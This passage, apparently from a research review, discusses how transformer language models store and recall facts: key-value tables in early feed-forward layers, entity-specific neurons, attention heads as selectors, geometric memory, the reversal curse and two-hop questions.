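Entity vectors can replace a key-value layer only if they already contain the facts when they enter the network. In a real language model they mostly cannot, because names often consist of several tokens that other names share. If early feed-forward layers add the attributes, as the evidence on subject enrichment suggests, those layers can work as a table whose keys are names and whose values are bundles of attributes. The geometric view then describes a division of labour and is compatible with key-value storage.

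*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports neurons in early feed-forward layers that respond to one particular entity, which would suit such a table. Suppressing one of these neurons made Qwen2.5-7B lose facts about that entity only, and activating a single neuron was often enough to steer the model towards the entity's facts. A table like this needs one entry per entity instead of one per fact. It is probably not the only arrangement, since Google DeepMind's study found that largely different neurons mattered for different facts about Michael Jordan.

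In a second construction, Ravfogel and colleagues use attention instead of a feed-forward layer as the selector, with one head for each relation. This is closer to what Geva, Bastings and colleagues found in pretrained models, where attention copies the requested attribute from the subject's position.

The boundary between writing and selecting may not be sharp. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) treats each layer as a step that may extract part of an attribute from the weights, transform the entity's representation to make extraction easier, or put the result into a readable form. In this account, the layers involved need not be adjacent.

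The division can also change with the task. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), transformers memorised random sequences of two symbols. Attention conveyed which sequence the model was processing, and the feed-forward layers stored the memories. With only two symbols, there was no entity whose embedding could have held the memories.

### Reversed and chained questions

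The two geometric accounts make different predictions about reversal. Like a key-value table, the construction by Ravfogel and colleagues predicts the reversal curse, because storing Ben's code in Ana's vector adds nothing about Ana to Ben's vector.

In the simplest form of geometric memory, Φ(u) · Φ(v) equals Φ(v) · Φ(u), so a model that learns a link in one direction also learns it in the other. This symmetry holds only if an entity has the same vector as a cue and as an answer, which is also a condition in Wang and Sun's work on conceptual binding. Real training may not meet this condition. On large graphs, Noroozizadeh and colleagues had to train their models on both directions of every edge before the models could find paths, although models trained on small graphs developed a geometry without this.

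The selector account predicts that a model can answer a two-hop question directly if the first entity's vector already contains the final answer. This would explain why Khandelwal and Pavlick found models that could give the birth year of a film's director with no visible trace of the director. For other combinations, the network has to rebuild the bridge entity's full vector partway through its layers, which it can do only if a later layer has an entry for that entity. The model therefore still needs facts at several depths, although one copy of the entity's entry could serve all its relations.

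Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that the delayed success of small transformers at chaining facts reflects a shift from associative to geometric memory. The standalone facts in those experiments count against this, because the models could almost never use them as second steps. They should have been able to if memorising single facts were enough to arrange the entities usefully. But the facts were random, so they may have contained too little wider structure for a geometry to capture.

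Shi's results leave the question open. When the vector for "Nadia's favourite programming language" came to resemble the one for "Scala", it might have gained information about the language's creator, or it might only have matched the key of an entry in a later layer. An experimenter could distinguish these possibilities by removing the information about the creator from the vector and leaving the rest intact. If the model still named Martin Odersky, a later layer must have supplied his name.
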